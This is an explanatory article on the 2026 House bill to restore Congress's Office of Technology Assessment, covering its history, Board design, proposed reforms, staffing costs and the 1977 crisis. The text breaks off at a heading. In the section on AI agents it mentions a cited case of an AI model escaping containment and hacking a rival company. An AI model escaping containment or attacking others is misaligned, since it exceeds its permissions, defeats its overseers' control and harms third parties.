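# The 2026 Bill to Revive Congress's Office of Technology Assessment

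## How Congress gets technical advice

On October 29, 2026, five members of the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 10946, a bill to restore the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency that worked for Congress until 1995. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, leads the group, which also includes Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. The restored agency would be called the Congressional Office of Technology. The bill's sponsors argue in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) that Congress needs its own independent experts to deal with artificial intelligence, fusion energy and biotechnology.

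Congress gets advice from executive agencies, companies, universities, trade associations and lobbyists. Harvard's Belfer Center, in a 2019 report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world". But many of these advisers have a stake in how Congress votes, and most members have no scientific training to help them check what they hear. The case for an office inside Congress rests on both problems.

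### Witnesses with a stake

The complaint that Congress lacks its own technical advice dates from the early 1960s. Federal spending on research was rising with the space race, and many of the government's scientists worked for agencies that answered to the president. When a committee of Congress had to decide whether to pay for a program, it usually heard from the agency that wanted to run it. The committee had few people of its own who could judge whether the program would work or whether a cheaper one would do.

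George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, admitted at a 1963 hearing that "we have to take a great deal on faith." In August of that year, Senator Edward Bartlett introduced a bill to give Congress its own Office of Science and Technology. He complained that committees far too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money." Two House members, the Democrat Emilio Daddario and the Republican Charles Mosher, later spent years building support for the cause. Mosher told the House in 1972 that the executive agencies had Congress "outmanned and outgunned." He wanted committees to be able to ask agency witnesses better questions and put alternatives to them.

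All of this testimony comes from people who wanted the office, and none of it includes a count of how often agency witnesses misled a committee. The best-known recent retelling, the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), is also advocacy. The group published it on the day the bill was introduced, and its chief executive is quoted in the sponsors' press release. Still, the complaint could be right even if every witness was honest, because an engineer who has spent five years on a design will tend to think well of it, and a committee that hears only from that engineer will probably do the same.

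Peter Blair, who wrote a book on OTA, notes that many people saw its creation as part of Congress's effort to reassert itself against President Richard Nixon. This was probably only part of the reason. Miller and Bartlett were already complaining in 1963, when Democrats held both Congress and the White House, and Nixon himself signed the law that created the office.

Opponents argued at the time, and in every later debate, that Congress already had two agencies that could perhaps do the job at a lower cost than a new bureaucracy. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from members and committees on every legislative subject, mostly within hours, days or weeks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the General Accounting Office until 2004, audits and evaluates federal programs for Congress and has had a separate science and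 technology team since 2019. Advocates of OTA replied that its work would complement that of CRS and GAO. The fullest source for much of this account is a history of OTA by CRS, which is itself one of the two agencies.

### What a technology assessment is

A technology assessment is a study, written for decision-makers, of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy choices it raises. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no single authoritative definition. The closest to an official one is the task Congress set in *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applying a technology.

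For example, in November 2002 GAO published a trial assessment of technologies for controlling the US border. Congress had told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial, and three senators had asked for one on this topic. After talking to congressional staff, GAO decided to focus on biometrics, which means identifying people by physical traits such as fingerprints or the iris of the eye. It held two meetings through the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, and took advice from 35 outside experts. They discussed how the government might use the technology and how it would affect privacy and civil liberties, which a purely technical study could have left out. A senator deciding whether to require scanners at the border needs to know how they would affect travelers as well as how well they work.

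Daddario had worked out much of the idea in a 1967 paper. He wanted assessments to cover desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences, and he separated a technology's direct effects from the indirect effects that follow from them. Direct effects are fairly easy to spot. Indirect effects get harder to trace over time because each comes to have many causes besides the technology. Daddario therefore wanted assessments to concentrate on effects that analysts could predict "with a useful degree of probability", which mostly meant short-term and measurable ones, and to take people's present values as given. He left slow changes in attitudes outside the main focus, though they might matter a great deal.

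Even then people disagreed about what counted as technology assessment. Daddario insisted that it was not forecasting, though it might use forecasts. A research staff that Nixon set up in the White House described it in 1970 as a "systematic planning or forecasting process". Congress avoided the argument in the 1972 Act by listing the office's tasks. The office is to identify the impacts of a technology, trace cause and effect "where possible", and point out where more research is needed. It is also to find other technologies and programs that might reach the same goal, and to compare their impacts. This last task addresses the complaint of the 1960s most directly, since an agency witness normally comes to defend one program.

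By design, OTA's reports set out options for Congress without recommending a particular policy. Daddario called assessment an aid to judgment and not a substitute for it. This approach is also practical, because members of both parties can use a list of options, whereas a recommendation is likely to please only some of them.

Whether such a study can be neutral is a harder question. Casten, one of the 2026 sponsors, has said that OTA gave Congress "an objective set of truths", so that members could argue about what to do rather than about the laws of thermodynamics. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argued that OTA's apparent objectivity was misleading, because somebody has to decide which effects to study and by what standard to judge them. These positions are closer than they look. A fingerprint scanner's error rate is a matter of fact,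 but whether a study of scanners should have a chapter on civil liberties is a choice, and people with different politics may well make it differently. If so, a study's neutrality depends a good deal on who chooses its questions.

### The office and its Board

Under the 1972 Act, which is still in force, the Technology Assessment Board largely controls OTA. The Board's voting members are six senators and six representatives, with three from the majority party and three from the minority in each chamber. The director of OTA is a nonvoting member. Each party therefore has six votes, whichever of them controls Congress. The Board needs a majority of its members, which is seven, to report a recommendation or issue a subpoena, so neither party can do either without at least one vote from the other.

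The Board sets the office's policies and appoints the director to a six-year term, but can remove the director sooner. The chair alternates between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. A separate advisory council has ten members from outside government and also includes the heads of GAO and CRS, which lets those two agencies see what OTA is doing.

Only committee chairs, the Board and the director can request an assessment. Chairs can do so for themselves or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee, and the director must consult the Board first. Any other member of Congress has to persuade one of them to make the request. Because committee chairs come from the majority party, the Board's even split between the parties matters most to the minority, which otherwise has to go through a chair from the other party.

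An even split also depends on leaders in both chambers making their appointments. The Speaker names the House members, and the Senate's president pro tempore (its senior presiding officer) names the senators. In the Congress that began in January 1995, the House never formally appointed its half, and the senators acted as OTA's board until the office closed.

OTA was small. Its budget started at $2 million in fiscal year 1974 and reached $21.3 million by fiscal 1995, its last full year. For most of its final decade, Congress capped the staff at 143, and the office relied heavily on outside contractors for specialist knowledge. It produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Congress ended its funding in 1995 as part of a wider drive to shrink the government.

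### How an office can exist without any staff

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but did not repeal the 1972 Act that created it. The U.S. Code still includes the Act's opening section, *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* (2024), in a chapter headed "Office of Technology Assessment". The office still exists in law, but it has no Board, director or employees.

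This is possible because Congress deals with permission and money in separate laws. An authorization permits an office to exist and sets out what it may do. An appropriation lets it draw money from the Treasury, normally for one year at a time. An authorization often includes a sum, but this only limits what Congress may appropriate later. In the 1972 Act, Congress authorized up to $5 million for OTA over the two fiscal years ending in June 1973 and June 1974, and "such sums as may be necessary" after that. The first appropriation, the $2 million mentioned above, was for the second of those years. The delay is probably why accounts differ on when OTA started. The Federation of American Scientists dates its launch to 1972, while others count from 1974.

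Congress might therefore be able to revive the office without the 2026 bill. A loose precedent is the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises federal agencies on their procedures. It also lost its funding in 1995, and Congress brought it back in 2009 with an appropriation of $1.5 million. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is cautious about whether the same would work for OTA, because the 1995 law that ended the funding also referred to the "abolition" of the office. CRS suggests that Congress might want to state its intention clearly. Congressional leaders would then have to appoint a Board, the Board would have to find a director, and the director would have to hire staff and find office space.

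Congress could revive the office more quickly by funding it without changing its design, which would also avoid a long argument about what the office should look like. But that would bring back the office Congress designed in 1972, including any flaws. The sponsors of the 2026 bill have chosen to change the design. The bill does not specify any funding, as Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, so even if it became law, the office would stay empty until Congress also passed an appropriation.

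### How a bill becomes law, or lapses

A member of the House introduces a bill, and the Speaker refers it to one or more committees that deal with its subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the bill and vote to send it on, but most bills get no committee action. If the committee approves the bill, the House majority's leaders decide whether to bring it to the floor for a vote. The Senate then follows a similar process. Both chambers must pass the same text before the bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

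The House passed the 1972 Act on February 8 of that year, after its science committee had reported on it. The Senate's rules committee considered it next, and the Senate passed an amended version on September 14. Members of both chambers then met in a conference committee to agree on a single text. The Senate accepted the result on September 22 and the House on October 4. Nixon signed it on October 13, eight months after the first House vote.

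A Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not passed both chambers by the end lapses. Its supporters must reintroduce it under a new number and start over. Creating the original office took bills in three successive Congresses. Daddario introduced a bill for a technology assessment board in 1967, his subcommittee held hearings on another in 1970, in the next Congress, and the Congress after that passed the one that became law. The revival has also had to start over. Takano introduced an earlier version of the present bill in February 2022, and LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022), an entry in an online bill tracker, shows that the House referred it to the Committee on House Administration, where it died.

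The sponsors of the 2026 bill, H.R. 10946, left themselves little time. About two months remained on the congressional calendar when Will reported on it on November 2, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Leaders can move a small bill quickly when they want to, often by adding it to a larger one that has to pass before a deadline.

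## What the 2026 bill would do

H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, is the fourth House bill of its kind. Mark Takano introduced the first in 2019 and others in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 and 2023 bills consist almost entirely of instructions to strike or insert words in the 1972 Act. They leave much of the Act unchanged, including the even split between the parties on the Board and the director's six-year term.

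Will describes the main provisions of the 2026 bill. Several match the earlier bills: the new name, the call for speed, the use of experts on leave from other jobs and the duty to coordinate with CRS and GAO. The 2022 and 2023 texts, which differ only in small points of drafting, go into much more detail and show what four of the five sponsors wanted three years ago. But the fifth, Jay Obernolte, is new to the group, and sponsors often change a bill to win over a new partner, so the older clauses are only a guide to what the 2026 bill may contain.

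| | 1972 Act | 2022 and 2023 bills | 2026 bill, as Will reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Office of Technology Assessment | Congressional Office of Technology | Congressional Office of Technology |
| Who may request a study | Committee chairs, the Board, the director | Any member or committee, the Board, the director | Not covered |
| Quick responses | No separate provision | Briefings and help with draft bills, without Board review | Answers within two weeks |
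| Policy options | Part of an assessment | Also for any member who asks | Not covered |
| Findings | Office may publish them | Office must publish completed ones | Not covered |
| Experts on leave | No separate provision | Yes, with no maximum term | Yes, for up to one year |
| Who appoints the Board | Speaker of the House; Senate president pro tempore | Majority and minority leaders of each chamber, jointly | Not covered |
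| CRS and GAO | Their heads sit on the advisory council | Must coordinate with the office to avoid duplication | Office coordinates with both |
| Money | "Such sums as may be necessary" | No change | No amount |

### What is new since 2023

The 2026 bill would give the office two weeks to answer. The older bills set no deadline and asked it to provide information "as expeditiously, effectively, and efficiently as possible", which would be hard to enforce. *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, a statement from the Federation of American Scientists on the day the bill was introduced, describes a fast track for emerging problems and a separate capacity for deeper assessments. The deadline presumably applies only to the fast track, since a serious study of a subject like fusion power would take longer than two weeks.

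Two weeks is not especially quick for Congress, since CRS already answers many requests within days. To be worth having, the new office will need to give members better answers than they can get now, which requires specialists.

The limit on temporary experts is also new. The 2022 and 2023 texts would let the director appoint scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research institutions "for a limited term, or on a temporary basis". Will reports that the 2026 bill limits these appointments to one year. A short term would help bring in a steady flow of newcomers, which is useful in a field like AI, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. But a scientist who has never worked in Congress may need several months to learn how it operates, and a full assessment can easily take longer than a year, so some of these experts would leave before their studies were complete.

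A time limit also does not prevent conflicts of interest among advisers. An engineer on leave from an AI company expects to return, and may be more protective of the company's interests during a twelve-month term than a three-year one. The older texts add no rule on conflicts of interest and leave the terms of these appointments to the Board's policies. The Board could keep the engineer off any question that affects the company, but in a small office that might exclude the person who knows the most about it.

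According to Will, the office would also report on emerging trends in science and technology "of national importance". Neither of the older texts contains a duty in those terms. OTA's director could propose a study, but the office existed mainly to respond to requests. A duty to report on trends would push the new office to raise subjects that no member has asked about, which seems useful because members cannot ask about a technology they have not heard of. The office would also have to decide which trends are important, and members of the two parties may disagree about that.

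### Who could ask for a study

Under the 2023 text, any member of Congress could submit a request to the Board without going through a committee chair. That covers 541 people, including the six nonvoting members who represent Washington and the territories. Members of the minority party would have the same formal right to ask as committee chairs.

A member who requested a study would not be guaranteed one. The Board would review each request, and the office would then decide whether to take it on. Where practicable, the office would have to tell the member how it reached its decision. It could give priority to the subjects the Board considered most relevant and important. This arrangement is a little awkward because the Board judges importance but the office makes the choice. If they disagreed, the Board would probably prevail, since it can remove the director.

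Letting all 541 members make requests, instead of only chairs, may do most to create demand for OTA's work. Erica Goldman, who works on policy for the Federation of American Scientists and supports the bill, writes in the group's *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that OTA closed because too few members ever used it. Other accounts of the closure put more weight on budget politics. But if Goldman is even partly right, it was a mistake to let only chairs make requests, since most members then had little reason to deal with the office and little to lose when it closed. The change would give many more members a reason to defend its budget.

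An office that receives 100 requests a year but can start only six studies will have to turn down 94 requests. How those requesters feel afterward will depend largely on whether the office can help them in other ways.

### A question about AI agents

Suppose a House member is drafting a bill on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, such as searching the web, sending email and buying things. The draft would require developers to test whether their agents stay within set limits. In *I Want My OTA*, the Federation of American Scientists cites a case in which an AI model broke out of containment and hacked into a rival company. The member's staff want to know whether the draft's definition of an agent would also cover an ordinary spam filter, and whether reliable tests exist.

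Under the 2023 text, members could call the office without going through a chair or the Board. One clause covers briefings, informal conversations and documents, and another technical help with legislation. In both cases, staff would have to be able to answer quickly from existing research and their own expertise. A specialist could read the definition that afternoon, point out that a spam filter also acts on a user's behalf without asking each time, and suggest narrower wording. The question about tests would take longer, since the specialist might read the published results, ask CRS whether it has written on the subject, and send the member a few pages on what the tests can and cannot detect. Under the 2026 bill's deadline, the member would receive all of this within two weeks.

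This route works only if somebody in the office knows the subject. If nobody does, the office can only answer after two weeks that it doesn't know, and the member may have to go back to the companies for an explanation.

Skipping the Board's review saves time, but it also lets an answer go out without anyone from the other party seeing it. Goldman draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice shapes decisions only when it is relevant, credible and legitimate, and that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually weaken the others. In Goldman's view, OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never became relevant enough to members' daily work. Quick responses are an obvious remedy, but they would also be the work most likely to damage the office's reputation, because one hasty answer read aloud in a floor debate could make members of the other party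 distrust the rest.

For a full assessment, the member would submit a broader question to the Board, such as how far any test can show that an agent will stay within its limits and what Congress might do about agents that don't. The Board would review the request, and the office would weigh it against others. If the office accepted, it would check with GAO and CRS that they were not already doing the same work, then bring in outside experts, such as a computer scientist on leave from a university. If it declined, the member would get an explanation where practicable and could still use the quick route.

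The 2022 and 2023 texts would also let the office share preliminary findings before a study was finished. This could matter a good deal for AI, because a full assessment may take a year or more, and by then developers would probably have released new models and the committee might have voted. An early finding would reach members in time, but it might turn out to be wrong, and a member who had relied on it in public would probably not welcome a correction.

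The older texts would also let members ask for "objective policy options." A single member would set the goal, and the office would suggest ways to reach it. One member might ask how to keep AI agents away from children, and another how to avoid new federal rules on agents. Both could get sound advice, especially if the staff described the drawbacks of every option, but the office would in effect be helping each member argue against the other.

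### Balancing requests from the two parties

The 2022 and 2023 texts contain a rule meant to stop either party from taking over the office's agenda. Each year, the office should do as many assessments for members of one party as for members of the other, "to the greatest extent practicable". Will does not mention the rule in reporting on the 2026 bill. If the sponsors have kept it, its effects would depend heavily on how often each party requests assessments.

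Suppose the office can take on six assessments in a year, and members of one party submit 30 requests while members of the other submit six. If the office accepted the same share of each party's requests, one in six, it would take five from the first party and one from the second. Under the balance rule, it would take three from each, or one in ten of the first party's requests and one in two of the second's.

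Such an imbalance is quite likely. The Center for Study of Responsive Law, which Ralph Nader founded, counts 50 Democrats and one Republican among the cosponsors of the 2019 House bill and only Democrats on the next two (CSRL 2026). This is some indirect evidence that Democrats would request more studies from the office. If they did, the rule would mostly help Republicans who were willing to ask for studies, and it might persuade some of them that the office was worth having.

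The rule gets harder to apply as one party submits fewer requests. If that party submits only one, strict equality would allow one study for each party and leave room for four more. The office could then argue that equality was no longer practicable and accept more requests from the other party. It could also use the remaining room for studies that the Board or the director proposed, which do not count toward either party's total. Without the word "practicable", a party that disliked the office could block all members' studies by requesting none.

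It is also unclear whether a request from a committee counts as a request from "members of one political party". If it does not, the majority could get extra studies through the committees it controls. The text doesn't explain how to count a request that a Democrat and a Republican submit together, either. An office under pressure to keep its totals equal would probably welcome joint requests, and members who realized this might look for a partner in the other party. That would be a good result, although the drafters may not have intended it.

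Quick responses would most likely fall outside the rule, which applies to "assessment activities". This seems right, since members would soon lose goodwill toward an office that had to refuse simple questions because their party had used up its share.

### Publication, appointments and reporting

Under the 1972 Act, OTA's findings "may be made available to the public". The 2022 and 2023 texts would add that the findings of completed analyses "shall" be made available, with the Act's exceptions, such as the one for classified information, still in place. The change would stop the Board from withholding a completed study that embarrassed one or both parties, but it would not apply to preliminary findings or quick responses. The public would therefore see the large studies but perhaps not the far more numerous short answers that members might act on.

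The older texts would also change who appoints the Board. The Speaker and the House minority leader would jointly choose the House members, and the Senate majority and minority leaders would jointly choose the senators. This would stop the majority from picking the minority's most pliable members. It would not prevent a repeat of 1995, when the House never formally appointed its half of the Board, and might make one more likely because either leader could delay the appointments.

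Two smaller changes would tie the office more closely to its users. The Board would hold a meeting at least once a year at which any member could suggest subjects. It would also report each year to the subcommittees that write Congress's own budget on the number of requests from members and committees, the number and type of studies that followed, and the progress of each study. If Goldman is right that OTA lacked demand, these numbers are worth collecting. But a subcommittee that wanted to cut the office's funding could cite them in any year when few members had made requests.

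### How much of this needs a new law

A new Board could probably make many of these changes without the bill, because it already sets the office's policies under the 1972 Act. It could direct the staff to publish every completed study, to answer simple questions from any member within two weeks and to hire scientists for short terms. Members could send their ideas for studies to the director, who can start one after consulting the Board. Congress would need to change the law to give members a formal right to submit requests, to alter how leaders appoint the Board and to rename the office. Putting the other changes in law would also make them harder for a later Board to abandon.

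Even if the bill passed, the office could not reopen without an appropriation, which only Congress can provide. An appropriation could reopen the office without the bill, but CRS raised a doubt about relying on funding alone. The bill could ease that doubt, because if Congress amended the 1972 Act in 2026, it would be hard to argue that Congress thought the office no longer existed.

A coalition of policy groups and scholars has asked congressional leaders to pursue funding and the bill at the same time. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), dated November 19, credits the bill with "important reforms" but puts the request for funding first. Its signatories want $20 million to hire the first staff and set up a physical office. Once open, the office could advise Congress on how to update its powers. That way, Congress could start hiring before settling every clause of the bill. But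 opening the office under the old rules might also reduce the pressure to change them, and most members would still have no formal right to request a study.

### What $6 million would buy

Will gives $6 million as the most recent funding request for the office, which predates the coalition's letter. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for Congress what bills would cost, is a reasonable guide to how many people that would pay for, because it also hires specialists to do nonpartisan work for members and would compete with the new office for some of the same people.

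In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, asked for $64.9 million for fiscal year 2027 to cover pay and benefits for the equivalent of 278 full-time employees. That is about $233,000 each, of which roughly $168,000 is salary. At this rate, $6 million would cover 26 people for a year, with nothing left for other expenses. CBO's whole request, including computers, data and consultants, is $76.3 million, or about $274,000 per employee. At that rate, $6 million would cover 22 people.

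OTA's own spending suggests a lower number. The coalition puts OTA's budget in its final full year at $48 million in today's dollars, or about $336,000 for each of the 143 staff Congress allowed it. That per-person figure is higher than CBO's, probably in large part because OTA spent heavily on outside contractors.

| Basis for the estimate | Cost per person | Staff for $6 million | Staff for $20 million |
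|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, pay and benefits only | $233,000 | 26 | 86 |
| CBO, whole budget | $274,000 | 22 | 73 |
| OTA, final full year in today's dollars | $336,000 | 18 | 60 |

These are rough numbers for an office that has been running for some time. In its first year, an office has to find space and buy equipment, but it also saves money on staff who join partway through. This is presumably why CBO expects its 11 new hires to cost only $800,000 in total in fiscal 2027. Security could be a larger expense than the sponsors expect. CBO discovered in fall 2025 that an intruder had accessed some of its email, and it expects to commit more than $7.1 million to cybersecurity this year, which is more than the new office's entire $6 million. A small office could probably rely on systems that Congress already runs, but its files would show which members were worried about which technologies, and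 outsiders might well want to read them.

If 16 of the 22 staff were analysts who each worked 230 days a year, they would have 3,680 working days in total. If each of the 541 members asked one quick question a year, and answers took an average of three days, quick responses would take about 1,620 days, or 44% of the analysts' time, leaving the equivalent of nine analysts for full assessments. If members asked two questions each, quick responses would take 88% of the time and leave the equivalent of about two analysts for everything else.

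The three-day figure is a guess, and some members would never ask anything. Still, the calculation suggests that an office with $6 million would have to choose between speed and thoroughness fairly soon after it became popular. A two-week legal deadline would tend to favor quick responses, because an assessment can be a month late without breaking any rule. The problem would be much less serious with $20 million. By the same method, an office of 73 people with the same share of analysts could answer two questions from every member with nearly three quarters of its analysts' time left.

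### Supporters and doubts

The sponsors agree that Congress needs more expertise but give somewhat different reasons. Takano says in Rep. Don Beyer's press release that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future", and he wants experts to give members unbiased feedback on legislation. Sean Casten is confident about judging energy technologies but says he knows less about cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. He also asks how many promising technologies Congress has failed to fund while it paid for dead ends. Obernolte, quoted by Will, wants laws to deal with complex problems "without unnecessarily hindering innovation".

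These aims could conflict. Answering Casten's question would require long comparisons of technologies competing for public money, while answering Takano's would require staff who can read a draft bill on short notice. Obernolte might find the office most useful when it showed that a proposed rule would do more harm than good. All three can support the bill because it offers some of each kind of work, and the Board would decide how much of each to do.

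The Federation of American Scientists, which has kept OTA's archive for decades, supports the bill. Its chief executive signed the coalition's letter, as did the heads of the Foundation for American Innovation and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten. Several of these signatories come from the political right or from groups wary of regulation, and their support may carry more weight with Republicans than that of the four Democratic sponsors. The signatories say they have different views on how to govern technology. They also claim that OTA saved the government several times what it cost, but they give no figure for the savings.

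Will's report quotes no opponent of the bill. The main objection is likely to be one made since the 1960s, that CRS and GAO can do the work. The coalition replies that the two agencies' "culture, focus, and mission" prevent them from filling OTA's place. The older texts were more diplomatic and required all three offices to coordinate to avoid "unnecessary duplication". Coordination is sensible, but those texts don't specify which office should give way when two want the same study. A skeptic could also argue that if an office has to coordinate with two others to avoid repeating their work, it must be fairly similar to them.

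Goldman, who supports the bill, believes OTA closed for lack of demand. If that is right, a new office could fail the same way, however well it is designed. The bill's sponsors have tried to make the office easier to use, but they cannot make members use it, and most of the evidence that members want such a service comes from people who already support the idea.

### The bill in December 2026

The bill started with four cosponsors besides Takano. By CSRL's count, the 2019 version had 51, the 2022 version 31 and the 2023 version 11. The comparison is not quite fair because the 2026 bill has had only a few weeks to gain cosponsors. Obernolte's support may also help the bill more than a long list of Democrats would, because no Republican had cosponsored the House bill since Elise Stefanik in 2019.

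The House sent the 2023 bill, like the one before it, to the Committee on House Administration, where LegiScan records no further action. The 2026 bill would naturally go there too. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a companion to the 2023 bill. Their bill went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and also stopped there, according to LegiScan. Will mentions no Senate companion in 2026, and the coalition credits only the five House members in its letter. Without a companion, the Senate would have to take up the House's text from scratch in the last days of the session.

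On December 5 the present Congress had 29 days left, including the holidays. A bill this new is very unlikely to pass both chambers by itself in that time. The coalition is interested in the stopgap law now funding the government, which expires in December. Congress will need to replace it with another spending law, and negotiators could add money for the office without waiting for H.R. 10946. But leaders would have to want this, and they will have many larger demands to deal with.

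If nothing passes, the proposal's prospects will depend partly on the midterm elections of November 3. The party that controls the House in January will choose the chairs of the House Administration Committee and of the subcommittee that writes Congress's budget, and either chair could stop the proposal by ignoring it. Any of the five sponsors who wins another term can introduce the bill again. They will probably need a new Republican partner in the Senate, because Tillis decided not to run again. The coalition is already asking for the office to be funded in the next Congress.

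## How the original office worked: the missile defense and polygraph studies

A full OTA assessment normally took 18 to 24 months and produced a report of 200 to 300 pages. *The OTA Legacy*, an archive that the agency's staff compiled as it closed in 1995, describes the method most fully and reprints articles by journalists, historians and OTA's own managers. Warner's *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, is more critical of OTA but describes much the same steps.

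### From a request to a report

An assessment usually began with OTA's staff asking a committee's staff what they needed, and often suggesting a subject. If the committee liked the idea, its chair sent a formal request, in most cases jointly with the senior member of the minority. A Senate aide told Warner that OTA was continually "lobbying" for requests. This was perhaps unavoidable, since committees also need to hear about technologies they have not thought to ask about.

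A screening group inside OTA then considered how interested Congress was, what staff the study would need and who had a stake in the answer. The director took the best proposals to the Technology Assessment Board. The Board's criteria included whether the technology would soon have a large and possibly irreversible effect, and whether OTA could add anything that others could not. According to Warner, the Board usually approved proposals by acclamation, at meetings of less than an hour. OTA's staff and the members' aides had normally settled any disagreement beforehand.

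A small team, typically a full-time project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, ran each study and contracted out large parts of the research. The team also recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, which met two or three times. Some panelists were experts and others represented industry, labor or consumer groups. OTA looked for people who disagreed and did not try to bring them to a consensus. Peter Blair, then one of OTA's assistant directors, explained in 1994 that if a consensus had been possible, Congress probably wouldn't have asked for the study. An industry's representative could correct mistakes about the industry but had no vote on the conclusions, for which OTA alone took responsibility.

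As many as 100 outside reviewers might then comment on a draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, but the director and the Board received a memo listing the major ones and OTA's replies. The Board reviewed the study for about two weeks. In Blair's account, it certified that OTA had followed the process faithfully but did not endorse the conclusions. He tells of a member who voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its policy options. Because the vote was not an endorsement, the member could release a sound study without having to defend it at home.

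George Brown, a California Democrat on the Board, was never quite satisfied with reports that only set out options. In 1984 he wondered whether Congress needed "clear strategic advice" instead, and in 1988 he proposed that OTA should be able to name the best option. His idea did not get far, and Blair wrote in 1994 that assessments seldom made specific recommendations.

OTA also did shorter work. Warner reports that in practice any member of Congress could ask for a briefing, workshop or background paper, because the director and the Board applied the 1972 Act's limits on requests only to full assessments. The director could spend up to $30,000 examining an issue without the Board's approval. This shorter work saved time but skipped some of the safeguards. The recent bills' provisions for quick responses would put this old practice into law.

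### Size and cost

Blair put the direct cost of an assessment at about $500,000 in 1994 and said that indirect costs were often substantial. Barton Reppert of the Associated Press reported in 1988 that OTA had 145 people and a budget of $16.6 million, and began 15 to 20 projects a year. That is between $830,000 and $1.1 million for each new project. This overstates the cost of one assessment, because the budget also paid for testimony and briefings, but it is a better guide than the direct cost to what such an office costs to run.

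Prices have a little more than doubled since the mid-1990s, so Blair's $500,000 would be about $1.1 million today. A budget of $6 million, one of the sums under discussion for the new office, would cover the direct costs of about five assessments and leave nothing for quick responses.

OTA was capped at 143 permanent staff, but temporary staff brought the total to about 200 by the 1990s. Two-thirds of them were researchers. About 40% of the researchers held temporary appointments tied to particular studies, and 58% had doctorates. The new bill's use of experts on leave therefore has a precedent, although OTA could keep its temporary staff until a study was finished.

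Sources differ on how many outsiders took part. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the number at nearly 5,000 panelists and workshop participants a year, while Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on the Board, told the House in 1995 that OTA drew on as many as 1,500 people in some years. Either number is large for an agency of this size. OTA released about 50 reports in a normal year, perhaps 15 to 20 of them full assessments.

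### The crisis of 1977

OTA did not work this way at first. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat and the Board's first chairman, proposed the first study to help his own health subcommittee, which had heard contradictory testimony about generic drugs from drug manufacturers and government experts. The Board had planned to consult its advisory council of outside experts before approving any study, but it approved this one without doing so because the council was not due to meet for another month. Harold Brown, the council's chairman, later resigned and suggested that OTA had become bogged down in trivial studies.

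Most of the senators on the Board had their own aides working inside OTA. An analyst who owes a job to a senator is unlikely to write a report that embarrasses that senator. Some other OTA officials complained that the arrangement did not fit a nonpartisan office.

In 1977 Emilio Daddario, the former congressman who had become OTA's first director, announced he would leave. William Safire, a *New York Times* columnist who had written speeches for President Nixon, claimed Kennedy had forced Daddario out and planned to replace him with an aide, Ellis Mottur. Colin Norman, who covered the affair for *Technology Review*, traced the allegation to Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican and the Board's vice chair. Holt resigned within a week of Daddario. She had just lost three arguments with Kennedy, over a Texas Instruments executive's place on the advisory council, a review of OTA that she expected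 to be biased, and a quick study of the data behind a proposed ban on saccharin. A week later Senator Richard Schweiker, a Pennsylvania Republican, also resigned, saying he no longer had time for OTA.

The charge against Kennedy was probably half right. Daddario had long said he would stay only until the office was running, and repeated this in his resignation letter, which OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* quotes. But Mottur did work at OTA, and the controversy died down only after he withdrew from consideration for the director's job. Norman, who doubted the takeover story, agreed that Kennedy dominated the Board.

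The Board's even split between the parties had not prevented this, because giving each party six votes did not ensure that its members would attend or vote together. By Norman's account, only the three House Republicans and one Democrat, Olin Teague, dissented on the few major votes. The Republican senators evidently offered Kennedy little opposition.

In July, negotiators from the two chambers cut about $1.6 million from OTA's budget request, leaving just over $7 million. Congress also capped the office's staff at 130, after it had grown from 42 in fiscal 1974 to 151 in fiscal 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service.

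Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware, was the next director. He won complete control over hiring, which separated OTA's staff from the members' offices. But he wanted OTA to concentrate on long-term subjects that it chose itself, and he tended to ignore committees that needed help soon. He left after about a year.

John Gibbons, a physicist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran OTA from 1979 to 1993. He kept Peterson's control over hiring and repaired relations with the committees, partly by surveying their needs every year. He also ended the cost overruns. The Federation of American Scientists attributes OTA's recovery to the Board's distance from the work, and Blair called this separation crucial to the office's reputation. But Peterson had already won much of that separation and still lost the support of Congress. Gibbons succeeded because he also did what the committees asked.

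### The missile defense paper

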